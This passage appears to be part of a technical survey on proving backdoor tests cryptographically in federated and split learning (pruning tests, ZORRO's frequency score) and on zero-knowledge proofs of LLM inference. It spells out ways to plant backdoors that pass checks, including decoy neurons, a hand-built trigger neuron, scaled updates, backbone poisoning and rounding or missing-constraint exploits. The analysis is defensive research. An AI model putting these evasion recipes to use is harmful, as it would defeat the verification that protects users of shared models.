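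Another solution keeps SecureNN but shows the server less. Giacomelli and colleagues describe a variant, also by Ishai and colleagues, in which the client commits separately to the messages between each pair of parties. The server then sees one party's record and the messages that party exchanged with the others. This requires privacy only against a single party, which SecureNN provides. With three parties, a cheating client again escapes detection in each repetition with probability at most 2/3, so the number of repetitions stays the same.

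### Does passing the test mean there is no backdoor?

With these repairs, an accepted proof would reliably show that the committed weights passed the pruning test. Nguyen and Thai go further and state as a theorem that a model which passes has no backdoor.

Their proof of this theorem relies on the order in which neurons are pruned. Pruning first removes neurons that nothing activates, then those that only the trigger activates, and finally those that ordinary inputs activate. Accuracy falls only in the last phase, so once it falls, the backdoor's neurons must already be gone.

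But this order is something that Liu and colleagues observed in a few backdoored networks, and they say that it holds only roughly. In the same paper, they describe an attack that breaks it:

1. The attacker trains a clean network.
2. It deletes the idle neurons.
3. It trains the smaller network on poisoned data until both the ordinary task and the backdoor work.
4. It puts the deleted neurons back, with their biases lowered so that they stay idle.

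The backdoor now shares its neurons with the ordinary task, and the restored neurons are decoys. A defender who prunes the network removes the decoys first and then starts to damage the ordinary task. In the face-recognition network, accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor began to fail. In the speech network, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. In the traffic-sign network, the backdoor's success rate stayed high throughout pruning.

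These models would still fail Nguyen and Thai's test, because the least active neuron is a decoy and deleting it changes nothing. But they disprove the assumption behind the theorem, because accuracy can fall while the backdoor remains intact.

### A backdoor that passes

It isn't hard to design a backdoor that passes this test. Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger could work by silencing a normally active neuron, and a client can build such a backdoor by hand.

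Take a digit classifier with one hidden layer, and suppose the attacker wants it to read any digit as a 7 when the top-left pixel is white. That pixel has the value 0 in ordinary images and 1 in triggered ones. The attacker sets up one hidden neuron with the output

t = max(0, 0.01 − pixel),

then adds 50 − 5,000t to the model's score for the label 7.

| | t | Added to the score for 7 |
|---|---|---|
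| Ordinary image | 0.01 | 0 |
| Triggered image | 0 | 50 |
| Any image, after the neuron is deleted | 0 | 50 |

Ordinary images get the same labels as before. On triggered images, the neuron outputs zero and the extra 50 points make the model label the image 7, unless another label was already ahead of 7 by more than 50 points.

The attacker must also ensure that this neuron is the least active. It can give any idle neuron a constant output of 1 and set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the neuron appears active but has no effect. If another neuron has an average below 0.01, the attacker can replace 0.01 with a smaller number and 5,000 with a correspondingly larger one.

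The test now deletes the backdoor's neuron. The model then labels every image as a 7, and its accuracy falls from 93% to about 10%. This drop is far larger than any reasonable threshold requires, so the model passes and the client can honestly prove that it passed.

Averaging with other clients' updates would weaken this backdoor, but the attacker can scale up its update, as in model replacement. Suppose there are ten equally weighted clients, the neuron's weights all start at zero, and the honest clients don't change them. Multiplying the attacker's changes by ten makes t equal to 0.1 on ordinary images and adds 500 − 50,000 · 0.1 = −4,500 to the score for 7. The submitted model therefore never predicts 7, which reduces its accuracy to about 84%. Deleting the neuron makes it always predict 7, and accuracy again falls to about 10%. The scaled model therefore also passes the pruning test,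 and averaging restores the intended backdoor.

### Clean models that fail

The test is also likely to reject most honest clients. Liu and colleagues note that a large share of a network's neurons can usually be removed without hurting accuracy, as earlier work on pruning networks for speed had found. The neurons they used as decoys are idle in honestly trained networks too. If a clean model has even one neuron that stays at zero on all the validation images, deleting it changes nothing and the model fails at any threshold above zero.

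A model without idle neurons could easily fail too, because pruning the least active neuron in a layer of hundreds rarely makes a difference of several percentage points. A very small threshold would let more of these models through, but models with an idle neuron would still fail.

An honest client could get around this with a harmless version of the attacker's trick, making an idle neuron output a small constant that cancels a large bias in the next layer. All the model's answers would stay the same, but deleting the neuron would ruin the model's accuracy. A client can therefore make almost any model pass, with or without a backdoor, so the server learns very little from a pass.

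Nguyen and Thai report no detection rate that would contradict this. They report that models trained under their framework reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92.5% on Imagenette, two image datasets, and take this as evidence that the framework barely affects accuracy. These figures do not measure how many backdoored updates the test caught or how many honest ones it rejected.

They present the protocol as a framework that can accommodate other tests, with the pruning test as an example. This fits their caveat, mentioned earlier, that the proof is only as good as the test. Replacing the test would leave most of the cryptography unchanged, but the client would have to simulate a different computation, and a more thorough test would usually take longer to prove.

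Pruning may be more useful in its original role as a repair. The full method of Liu and colleagues prunes a model and then briefly retrains it on clean data. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for the face backdoor, at most 2% for the speech backdoor and 29–37% for the traffic-sign backdoor, including when the attacker used decoys. Accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. A server with some clean data could do this to the finished shared model without asking clients for any proof. The repair might still fail, because Liu and colleagues could not rule out a backdoor designed to survive the retraining.

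## Worked protocol: a frequency test in split learning (2025)

Nguyen and Thai's client has to prove two runs of the whole model on every validation image. The client in *ZORRO*, a protocol by Sheybani, Pegoraro and colleagues, has much less to prove. The test uses only weights, and the client holds only a small share of them because the protocol is for split learning instead of federated learning.

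### Split learning

In split learning, the clients and the server hold different layers of one model. In the version used here, the client keeps the first few layers (the head) and the last few (the tail), and the server keeps the large middle part (the backbone). To train on an image, the client runs the head and sends the result to the server, which runs the backbone and sends its output back. The client then runs the tail and compares the answer with the correct label, and the gradients travel back through the same three parts. The images and labels never leave the client.

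Split learning suits weak devices because the client holds only a small part of the model. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the client holds 14,666 of about 11.2 million weights, or 0.13%. Researchers now also study split learning for adapting language models, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews this work.

The clients train in turn, each passing its head and tail to the next. Their updates are not averaged, so a malicious client's changes are not diluted, and later honest clients unknowingly build on the manipulated model, as *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) points out. The server also has no parallel updates to compare, so distance tests such as Krum do not apply.

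### One round

A client's turn works like this:

1. The client receives three earlier checkpoints from the previous client, each consisting of a head and a tail. It also receives the update that produced each checkpoint and a pointer to the one it should continue from. The server supplies hashes for checking them.
2. It trains from the recommended checkpoint, and the server uses the matching backbone.
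3. It gives all four checkpoints, including its own, a score. A higher score means stronger suspicion of a backdoor.
4. It drops the checkpoint with the highest score and points to the one with the lowest.
5. It proves to the server and to the next client that it followed these rules, and passes on the three remaining checkpoints.

An attacker wants the pointer to end up on its own checkpoint. If it follows the rules, its checkpoint should get a high score and drop out. If it breaks them, its proof fails and the server can exclude it.

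The client proves that it ranked the checkpoints correctly, and there is no threshold to pass. Both an attacker and an honest client with unusual data can therefore always complete the proof, although the other clients may lose the honest client's contribution.

### The score

The test comes from *FreqFed* (2023), a defence for federated learning. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a mixture of wave patterns, from slowly varying (low frequency) to rapidly alternating (high frequency). *FreqFed* argues that networks learn low frequencies first and that most of the energy in their weights is there. A backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so planting one should cause large low-frequency changes.

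*FreqFed* groups the clients' updates by similarity and keeps the largest group, which requires an honest majority. In split learning, the updates start from different checkpoints, so *ZORRO* looks only at their size. The client arranges its update in a square matrix U and computes

D = C U Cᵀ,

where C is a fixed matrix of cosines and Cᵀ is C with rows and columns swapped. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the low-frequency entries of D.

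For a 2 × 2 matrix, C has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), apart from a constant factor. If U has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), then D has the rows (10, 0) and (−2, 4). Only the top-left entry counts as low-frequency at this size, so the score is 10. For ResNet-18, the 14,666 weights fill a 122 × 122 matrix with 218 places left over. The 1,891 low-frequency entries are those whose row and column numbers, counted from zero, add up to less than 61.

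The client then divides the oldest checkpoint's score by β = 0.7 and multiplies the newest one's by β, so that training moves forward when nobody is attacking.

| | Oldest | Second | Third | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client: raw scores | 10 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Adjusted | 14.3 | 9 | 8 | 7.7 |
| Attacker: raw scores | 10 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Adjusted | 14.3 | 9 | 8 | 14 |

The honest client drops the oldest checkpoint and points to its own. Because 14.3 is more than 14, the attacker also drops the oldest, and the backdoored checkpoint stays in the queue. But the pointer goes to the third checkpoint, and the next client continues from there. In the next round, the backdoored checkpoint loses its discount and will probably drop out.

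With these numbers, an attacker's checkpoint is chosen if its raw score is below 8/0.7, or about 11.4. Without the discount (β = 1), clients ignored the newest honest checkpoint about 90% of the time, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 23.58%. With β = 0.5, the backdoor worked on 34.94% of triggered images. Sheybani and colleagues tested only β values of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

### Proofs from secret keys

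The proofs belong to a family based on vector oblivious linear evaluation, or VOLE, a protocol that gives two parties linked random numbers. Baum, Dittmer and colleagues (2023), in *Sok*, survey this family. For each secret value x, the client holds x and a tag M. The server holds a key K for that value and a single global key Δ that it uses for all values. They satisfy

M = K + Δx.

Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 11, Δ = 4, x = 3 and K = 5. Then M = 17, which wraps to 6. To reveal x, the client sends 3 and 6, and the server checks that 5 + 4 · 3 wraps to 6. To claim that x was 2, the client would have to lower the tag by Δ, which it does not know. Its chance of guessing Δ is 1 in 11 here, and negligible in a large field. The tags therefore work as commitments.

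Both sides can add committed values without exchanging messages. If the client also holds y = 2 with the key 7, its tag is 15, which wraps to 4. The two values sum to 5, the tags to 10 and the keys to 12, which wraps to 1. These sums fit the same equation, because 1 + 4 · 5 = 21 wraps to 10. Multiplying by a public number works the same way.

Multiplying two secrets takes more work. Wolverine, the protocol that Sheybani and colleagues use, checks each product against committed products of random numbers. To show that 3 · 2 = 6, the client might use 5 · 4, which wraps to 9. It reveals the differences 3 − 5 = −2 and 2 − 4 = −2, which say nothing about 3 and 2 as long as 5 and 4 stay secret. The product must then equal

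9 + (−2) · 4 + (−2) · 5 + (−2)(−2) = −5, which wraps to 6.

This uses only additions and multiplications by public numbers, so the server can check it with the tags. A client could cheat by making both products wrong by the same amount. To prevent this, the server opens a sample of the random products, chosen at random, and shuffles the rest before assigning them to real ones.

According to Baum and colleagues, these proofs are fast and need little memory, but the amount of data sent usually grows in proportion to the size of the circuit. They also convince only the holder of the secret keys, since anyone who knows Δ can forge tags. This is why the client runs the proof with both the server and the next client. If the next client is malicious and falsely reports a failure, the server still has its own result.

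### Checking the transform with a random vector

The client does not compute D inside the circuit. It supplies D as part of the witness and proves that D is correct with a method by Rūsiņš Freivalds from the 1970s. The server picks a random vector r, and the circuit checks that

D r = C (U (Cᵀ r)).

Multiplying from right to left replaces products of whole matrices with products of a matrix and a vector.

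Suppose a client in the 2 × 2 example wants to lower its score from 10 to 1, so it claims that D has the rows (1, 0) and (−2, 4). If r = (1, 0), the right side is (10, −2) and the left side is (1, −2), so the check fails. If r = (0, 1), both sides are (0, 4), because the column with the false entry is multiplied by zero. Of the four vectors made of zeros and ones, only (1, 0) and (1, 1) expose the client.

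A false matrix passes one check with probability at most 1/2, so 40 independent checks reduce the error to at most 2⁻⁴⁰. If the server instead draws the entries of r from the whole field of p elements, the error of one check is at most 1/p, so one check is enough when p is large. *ZORRO* describes the version with zeros and ones as repeatable but gives no number of repetitions.

As with other random challenges, the client must commit to U and D before it learns r. The public inputs to the proof therefore include a hash of each transformed matrix.

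### What the shortcut saves

For a 122 × 122 matrix, computing D directly takes two matrix products, or about 3.6 million multiplications. One random check takes about 45,000, or 81 times fewer, which is consistent with the speed-up of about two orders of magnitude that Sheybani and colleagues measured. However, 40 repetitions would take about half as many multiplications as computing D directly.

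The shortcut reduces local arithmetic, but it requires the client to commit to another 14,884 numbers per checkpoint. The direct version would need no extra communication, because every multiplication in the transform is by a public cosine, and VOLE-type proofs handle such multiplications without messages or multiplication checks. Sheybani and colleagues attribute the direct version's overhead partly to computing cosines inside the circuit, but the cosines are fixed, so the client can compute them in advance in either version.

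The hashes, absolute values and comparisons probably take more computation than the other steps. The circuit hashes four checkpoints and their transforms with SHA-256, which takes over 20,000 AND gates per 512 bits of input.

Sheybani and colleagues report a proving time of under 10 seconds for a million client weights and under 200 MB of communication for up to ten million. The communication figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the circuit. Hashing ten million 32-bit weights once takes over 12 billion AND gates, so the client would have to send about 1.5 GB even at one bit per gate. The measurement probably covers only part of the circuit. The timings come from a server with a large multi-core processor, so a phone would be much slower.

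Memory is less of a problem. The proof needed at most 943 MB for the largest client part, which had 419,336 weights. Split training of the same type of network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, took about 860 MB, and the device can reuse that memory for the proof once training ends.

### Results

In the standard experiment, two of ten clients were malicious, and three quarters of their training data were poisoned. Training usually started from a model that honest clients had already trained for three rounds. The removal rate in this table covers only rounds in which the queue contained a backdoored checkpoint. It is the share of those rounds in which the client dropped a backdoored checkpoint.

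| Dataset | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, ZORRO | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.29% | 4.45% | 86.10% |
| MNIST | 100.00% | 36.99% | 100.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.00% | 1.38% | 58.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.98% | 0.30% | 100.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.96% | 0.07% | 94.10% |
| Forest Cover Type | 87.40% | 0.03% | 94.99% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed within about 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy without an attack. With two other network designs on CIFAR-10, the removal rate fell to 55.48%, but the backdoor's success rate on triggered images stayed below 6%. As in the example with the score of 20, a backdoored checkpoint in the queue does little harm if the pointer never reaches it.

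The other rounds, which dropped a clean checkpoint and kept a backdoored one, also had valid proofs. Sheybani and colleagues say their proofs attest that the client's layers are benign, but the proofs show only that the client applied the ranking rule.

On MNIST, clients removed every backdoored checkpoint, but the average backdoor success rate was still 36.99% because the trigger worked every time in one of the three runs. The trigger was a white rectangle in the corner, where MNIST images are always black. The researchers then trained three clean models and showed them digits with the rectangle. Each model gave all of these digits the same label, but the label differed between models. If that label happens to be the attacker's target, a clean model will have a measured backdoor success rate of 100%.

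This explanation is plausible, since with ten labels the chance of at least one such match in three runs is about 27%. The researchers stress that the attacker cannot choose the label. However, the attacker could still look it up and exploit it, which no test for planted backdoors would prevent.

### Attackers who adapt

The protocol also limited several adapted attacks on CIFAR-10. These runs used a second server, whose different software slightly changed the results. The ordinary attack reached 80.41% without a defence and 3.16% with it. With the defence, attackers who clipped their updates and added noise reached 6.20%. Those who targeted unusual inputs, such as pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, reached 1.27%, compared with 95% without a defence.

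Six of the runs, including the ordinary attack, ended with the same accuracy and the same backdoor success rate of 3.16%, probably because no client continued from a backdoored checkpoint, so the final model did not depend on the attack. One of the six was an attack designed to manipulate the frequencies. Its removal rate of 94.66% also matched that of the ordinary attack, which suggests that it barely affected the ranking, though a stronger attacker might do better.

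Another group's results for the federated version give some reason for caution. In *TrojanDam* (2025), *FreqFed* initially caught over 90% of poisoned updates from attackers who divided a trigger among several clients. But the updates it missed made later ones harder to detect, and the backdoor's success rate rose to about 40% by round 600.

It is also unclear how much the frequencies contribute. If an update's entries formed no pattern in the matrix, all frequencies would have about the same typical size, and the score would measure only the update's length. The arrangement of entries in the matrix is somewhat arbitrary, since neighbouring entries can belong to unrelated units.

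The published comparisons do not show whether the transform is needed, because none of them includes a score computed on the untransformed update. Using the Euclidean length of the low-frequency part instead of the sum of absolute values gave a similar backdoor success rate of 2.65%, while using cosine distance, which ignores size, gave no protection. If scoring the untransformed update worked equally well, the client could prove a simple norm without computing the transform, but the test would presumably share the weakness of norm limits against slow backdoors.

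### Does the circuit score models or updates?

*ZORRO* contains two printed algorithms that disagree. The detection algorithm scores updates. The proof circuit hashes and scores whole models.

The defence would do almost nothing if it scored whole models instead of updates. Suppose the shared starting weights have a low-frequency score of 1,000, an honest update adds 10 and a backdoored one adds 30. The updates differ by a factor of three, but the models score 1,010 and 1,030. The discount for the newest checkpoint would reduce the backdoored model's score from 1,030 to 721, well below the others, so the pointer would go to that model. The experiments therefore almost certainly scored updates.

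A circuit that scores updates must also check that each update is the difference between the new model and its starting point. Otherwise, an attacker could submit a backdoored model with an update of all zeros and get a score of 0. According to the text, the proof includes this check, but the printed circuit does not. Adding it would create little overhead, since subtraction needs no messages. The subtraction described in the text uses the previous client's model, but the pointer may have sent the client back to an older one, so the circuit should instead subtract the checkpoint where the client started training.

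The algorithms also apply β differently. The circuit does not discount the newest checkpoint's score when finding the worst score. In the earlier example, it would compare 14.3 with 20, rather than with the discounted 14, and drop the backdoored checkpoint immediately. This rule may well be better, but an honest client that followed the other algorithm would fail the proof.

The circuit as printed also doesn't connect the best and worst scores to particular checkpoints. An honest next client can check most of this itself, because it receives the three remaining checkpoints and their updates and can score them. It needs the proof mainly to verify that the missing checkpoint was correctly dropped. The server sees none of the weights, so it relies entirely on the proof.

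### A backdoor in the server's layers

The score covers the head and tail, but a client also changes the backbone through the gradients it sends. An attacker could compute these gradients from mislabelled images containing a trigger and leave its own head and tail unchanged. The update to its head and tail would be zero, so no checkpoint could score lower. The rules would then direct the next client to the backdoored backbone, and the attacker could prove that it had followed them.

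This attack seems feasible because the tail of ResNet-18 is a single layer that turns 512 features into ten scores. The backbone only has to give triggered images the features of the target label. Sheybani and colleagues do not report testing the attack, but they say a server could combine their protocol with an inspection of its own layers. This attack makes such an inspection look necessary. *SecureSplit* (2026), a server-side defence for clients that train in parallel, had the lowest backdoor success rate of the methods compared when three of eight clients were malicious.

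*ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to a related form of split learning to guard against participants who manipulate their part of the computation. Such a proof could stop a client from inventing gradients, but the client could still compute correct gradients from mislabelled images.

### Who sees the weights

The proof hides the client's weights only from the server. The next client receives them in full, along with the update. If no attack disrupts the queue, each checkpoint stays in it for three turns, so three other clients see it. In federated learning, secure aggregation is meant to prevent this kind of exposure. If one of those clients colludes with the server, the two have the entire model.

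The server also learns the best and worst scores in every round, because both are public inputs. These scores can reveal that a client's data are unusual, especially when the client's own checkpoint drops out. The published hashes include no secret random number, so the server can test a guess at the weights against them.

The server also receives the head's output for every training image, and the proof does not protect these outputs. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* cites several attacks that exploit what clients send, including UnSplit, which tries to reconstruct the inputs, the labels and the client's layers.

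## The cost of proving neural-network computations

The client in *ZORRO* proves a calculation on its weights without running the model inside the circuit. Accuracy tests, activation tests and trigger searches require running the model there, often thousands of times, and the client has to prove every run. Whether such a test is practical depends mostly on how long one run takes to prove. Most recent progress in reducing that time comes from work on proving which language model answered a customer's question, but a client testing its own model could use the same methods.

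### From a layer to a circuit

A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a non-linear function to the results. The weights and activations are fractions, while a circuit works with whole numbers, so the client has to round them first. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, describe the basic method. To store values in b bits, the client divides them by the scale

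s = max|x| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

and rounds the results.

With 8 bits, the largest value becomes 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01 and a weight of 0.374 becomes 37. If the largest activation is 12.7, the scale is 0.1 and an activation of 2.46 becomes 25. Their product is 37 · 25 = 925 in units of 0.001, or 0.925, while the exact product is about 0.920.

The next layer expects activations in units of 0.1, so the circuit has to divide 925 by 100 and round down. As with the square roots in Han and colleagues' test, the prover supplies the answer. Here the client gives a quotient q and a remainder r, and the circuit checks that

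925 = 100q + r and 0 ≤ r < 100.

Only q = 9 and r = 25 satisfy both conditions, so the next layer receives 9, which stands for 0.9.

The circuit must also prevent sums from wrapping around at the prime. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover for large language models that uses a prime just below 2³¹, because numbers of that size are fast to process. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can already reach 2²⁹, so the circuit needs a proven bound at every step.

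### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Multiplying the activations of 512 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads) by a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix takes about 2.1 billion multiplications. A circuit with a separate constraint for each would be enormous. The sumcheck protocol avoids this by letting the client prove the value of a long sum in a few short rounds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that the work of proving a matrix product then grows only with the size of the matrices. The two input matrices here hold about 5 million numbers. The client still has to compute the product, but GPUs do that quickly.

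For example, an entry of a matrix product with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and activations 2, 1, 3, 2 is 2 + 2 + 9 + 8 = 21. Two bits (x, y) index the four positions in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). The weights are then the values of w(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y, and the activations are the values of v(x, y) = 2 + x − y. The arithmetic is in a finite field large enough that nothing below wraps around.

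1. The client claims that the sum is 21. It adds up w · v over both values of y, keeps x as a variable X, and sends the result, 4 + 9X + 4X². The server checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 4 and 17, add up to 21.
2. The server picks a random X, say 5, where the polynomial equals 149. The client sends w(5, Y) · v(5, Y) = 77 − 4Y − Y². The server checks that the values at Y = 0 and Y = 1, which are 77 and 72, add up to 149.
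3. The server picks a random Y, say 3, where the new polynomial equals 56. The client proves from its commitments that w(5, 3) = 14 and v(5, 3) = 4, and the server checks that 14 · 4 = 56.

Suppose the client claims 23 instead. It can pass the check in step 1 by sending 5 + 9X + 4X², which equals 5 at X = 0 and 18 at X = 1. But at X = 5 this polynomial equals 150 instead of the true value, 149, so the client must defend another false claim. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the client has at most a 2/p chance in each round of ending up with a true claim, where p is the size of the field. Solberg draws these random numbers from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, because a field of about 2³¹ would leave too high a chance of successful cheating.

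A sum of 1,024 products takes ten rounds. To check a whole matrix at once, the server first combines the matrix's entries using random multipliers, much as Freivalds' check does in *ZORRO*.

### Looking up activations

Sumcheck works well for sums of products, but functions such as exponentials and square roots are awkward to write this way. For these, the client and server agree on a table that lists every possible input and its output. The client then proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

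Suppose the function replaces negative numbers by zero and the possible inputs are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The table contains the pairs (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Adding ten times the output to the input turns each pair into a single number, −1, 0, 11 or 22. (A real protocol uses a random multiplier instead of ten.) If a layer applies the function to 2, −1 and 2, the client states that it used 22 twice and −1 once. The server picks a random point X and checks that

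1/(X − 22) + 1/(X + 1) + 1/(X − 22) = 2/(X − 22) + 1/(X + 1).

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by its count. If the client used the false pair (2, 1), encoded as 12, the left side would contain 1/(X − 12). No table entry produces that term, so the sides would differ at almost every X. The client proves these sums with further sumchecks, so the server never sees the individual terms.

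In a small field, the client could cheat by using the same false pair p times. The pair's terms would add up to p/(X − 12), which is zero in the field, so the equation would not detect the cheating. Solberg's largest proof for one model makes 720 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable splits them into 726 groups of fewer than p lookups each.

### What one missing constraint does

The division step is secure only if the proof enforces the condition 0 ≤ r < 100. If a programmer forgets this check, the client can choose q = 50 and r = 925 − 5,000 = −4,075, which the field stores as p − 4,075. The equation 925 = 100q + r still holds, but the next layer receives 50 instead of 9. By choosing quotients freely, a client could make the model give any answers it liked and pass any accuracy test, all with a valid proof.

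Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, report that attackers have forged transactions by exploiting missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems. Developers still have a reason to remove checks, since many are redundant and all take time to prove. Xue and colleagues' tool removed a quarter of the constraints on average and cut proving time by a third.

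Removing checks by hand is risky because a check can be redundant only as long as another check stays in place. For example, suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and requires both x and y to lie between 0 and 10. Either range check follows from the other and the equation, so one of them can be removed safely. If both are removed, the circuit also accepts x = 1,000 and y = −990.

Solberg tested this kind of failure. One forged proof contained a normalisation step that had wrapped around at the prime modulus. The verifier rejected it, but accepted the same proof after Solberg removed one bound from the circuit.

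Xia and colleagues found a more basic gap in a reworked public version of zkLLM, a well-known prover from 2024. The code rejected corrupted activations and truncated weight files, but it accepted proofs after the weight values were changed, because nothing tied those values to the proved claim. A backdoor test built on this code would be worthless, since the client could run it on any weights.

### Where the time goes

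The prover must recompute the model in field arithmetic, commit to the intermediate results, run the sumchecks and lookups, and open the commitments at random points the server picks. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that no single step was always the slowest. When zkLLM processed 1,024 tokens, opening commitments took the most time, at 36% of the total. At 2,048 tokens, recomputing the model took 44%.

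Some of the proving time does not grow with the length of the input. In a prover for fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters, opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds for any input between 64 and 2,048 tokens, while the time to open the intermediate results grew from 6 to 55 seconds. The fixed time helps with backdoor tests, which run the same weights on many inputs. Solberg proved four sequences of 4,096 tokens together in 2.7 times the time for one.

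Attention takes a lot of computation to prove because of the softmax function. In each attention head, the model scores every token against itself and every earlier token, and softmax turns each token's scores into shares that add up to one. This takes an exponential for every score and a division for every token. A sequence of 4,096 tokens has about 8.4 million scores per head. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 heads in each of its 64 layers, which makes about 21 billion scores. Sable needs a lookup and a committed value for each score, so the scores account for about a fifth of its 108 billion lookups. At 16,384 tokens there are 16 times as many scores, and they account for nearly half of the lookups. Sumcheck makes proving a matrix product much less work than writing it out, but the prover must still do work for every lookup.

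Normalisation causes a different problem. Many language models divide each token's activations by their root mean square, which requires an inverse square root. Models compute few of these compared with attention scores, but the inputs can vary widely. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, Yoon and colleagues found inputs ranging from 0 to about 65,461. A table with 2¹⁶ entries covers that range in steps of almost exactly 1, and 66% of the inputs fell on the entry for zero. With tables of this size, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about 1,500-fold.

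Using 2²⁴ entries only in the normalisation tables fixed the problem, but larger tables take longer to prove. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged two other kinds of table from 2¹⁶ to 2²⁴ entries in the small model GPT-2, the proving time rose from just over 100 seconds to 266. A table size that works for one model may fail for another. Wang (2026) used 2¹⁶ entries throughout in *NanoZK* and measured almost no loss of accuracy, but on much smaller models.

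### The proved model differs from the model in use

Rounding changes individual answers even when it does little harm overall. Solberg found that the rounded and original versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed on the most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the rounded model scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%. So a proof that the rounded model passed a test is only indirect evidence about the original.

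An attacker could exploit the difference between the original model and the rounded version in the proof circuit to evade a backdoor test. Suppose the circuit rounds weights to the nearest 0.01, and the attacker changes 1,000 of one unit's weights from 0 to 0.004. These weights all round back to 0, so the proved model is unchanged. In the original model, a trigger that sets the 1,000 inputs for those weights to 1 adds 4 to the unit's total, which may be enough to activate a backdoor.

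The server can prevent this attack by requiring clients to submit the same rounded weights they tested. The activations may still differ, because the circuit rounds them at every layer and the deployed model may not. To remove the difference completely, everyone would have to run the shared model in the circuit's integer arithmetic and accept the loss of accuracy.

Another option is to prove the original floating-point arithmetic. Yoon and colleagues estimate that proving the main matrix products in one block of a 14-billion-parameter model this way would take about 34 hours for a single token. The rounded version took 95 seconds. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the circuits for non-linear functions by up to three orders of magnitude at full precision, but the matrix products are still slow to prove.

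*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the floating-point model and checks randomly chosen pieces of its computation, allowing for small rounding errors. The method is meant to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, since that makes a large share of the pieces wrong. At the default settings, a prover could falsify just under half of the computation and still be accepted. A client with a backdoor might need to falsify only a few answers, so this approach seems poorly suited to backdoor tests.

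### Current speeds

Proving has become much faster since zkLLM. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. Solberg's Sable is about as fast on large models but is not yet zero-knowledge, and roughly 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. *NanoZK* proves each layer separately. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proves GPT-2's computations on an ordinary processor.

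Dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives a rough comparison of these systems. The rates below are in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the rates are based on only those parameters.

| System | Hardware | Parameters used | Tokens | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Weights hidden? |
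|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | H100 GPU | 16.2 billion (of 400.7 billion) | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 0.56 | yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 32.5 billion | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s | 0.48 | no |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 3.3 billion (of 30.5 billion) | 4,096 | 85 s | 6.27 | no |
| NanoZK, one block | one CPU | about 0.2 million | – | 94 s | – | yes |
| zkGPT | 16-core CPU | 124 million | about 32 | 21.8 s | about 5,500 | yes |
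| zkLLM (2024) | A100 GPU | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | 30.2 | yes |

The figures for FlashProve, Sable and zkLLM come from Solberg. Xia and colleagues inferred the figure of 32 tokens for zkGPT from the size of its matrices, so its rate is only a rough estimate. FlashProve's proofs check one output token per sequence by default, which would be enough for a test in which the model outputs a single label.

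The *NanoZK* row covers one block of a very small model. Wang projects about 14 minutes for all of GPT-2 on a GPU but did not measure it. Wang also reports that the part of a block after attention takes 6.3 seconds to prove at any width up to 768. This is surprising because the circuit always has 2¹⁷ rows, and that part of a GPT-2 block contains about 4.7 million weights, or 36 per row. A missing constraint can easily go unnoticed, so someone should check that the circuit covers all the weights.

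Proving is still far slower than running the model, though the ratio depends heavily on the baseline. Xia and colleagues measured a slowdown of 249 to 341 times for one layer in zkLLM, and 5,000 to 11,000 times for a fine-tuning step. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an efficient system takes to read the same prompt. Pogorelec (2026) gives a similar range in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software for running the rounded model, but about 90 times as long as a faster standard system.

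### How long a backdoor test would take

Suppose a client has a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and wants to prove its answers on 1,000 prompts of 512 tokens each, or 512,000 tokens in total. At FlashProve's rate, this takes

1.3 × 10⁹ · 512,000 · 0.56 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 373 seconds,

or about 6 minutes. At zkLLM's rate of 30.2 picoseconds, it takes about 5.6 hours.

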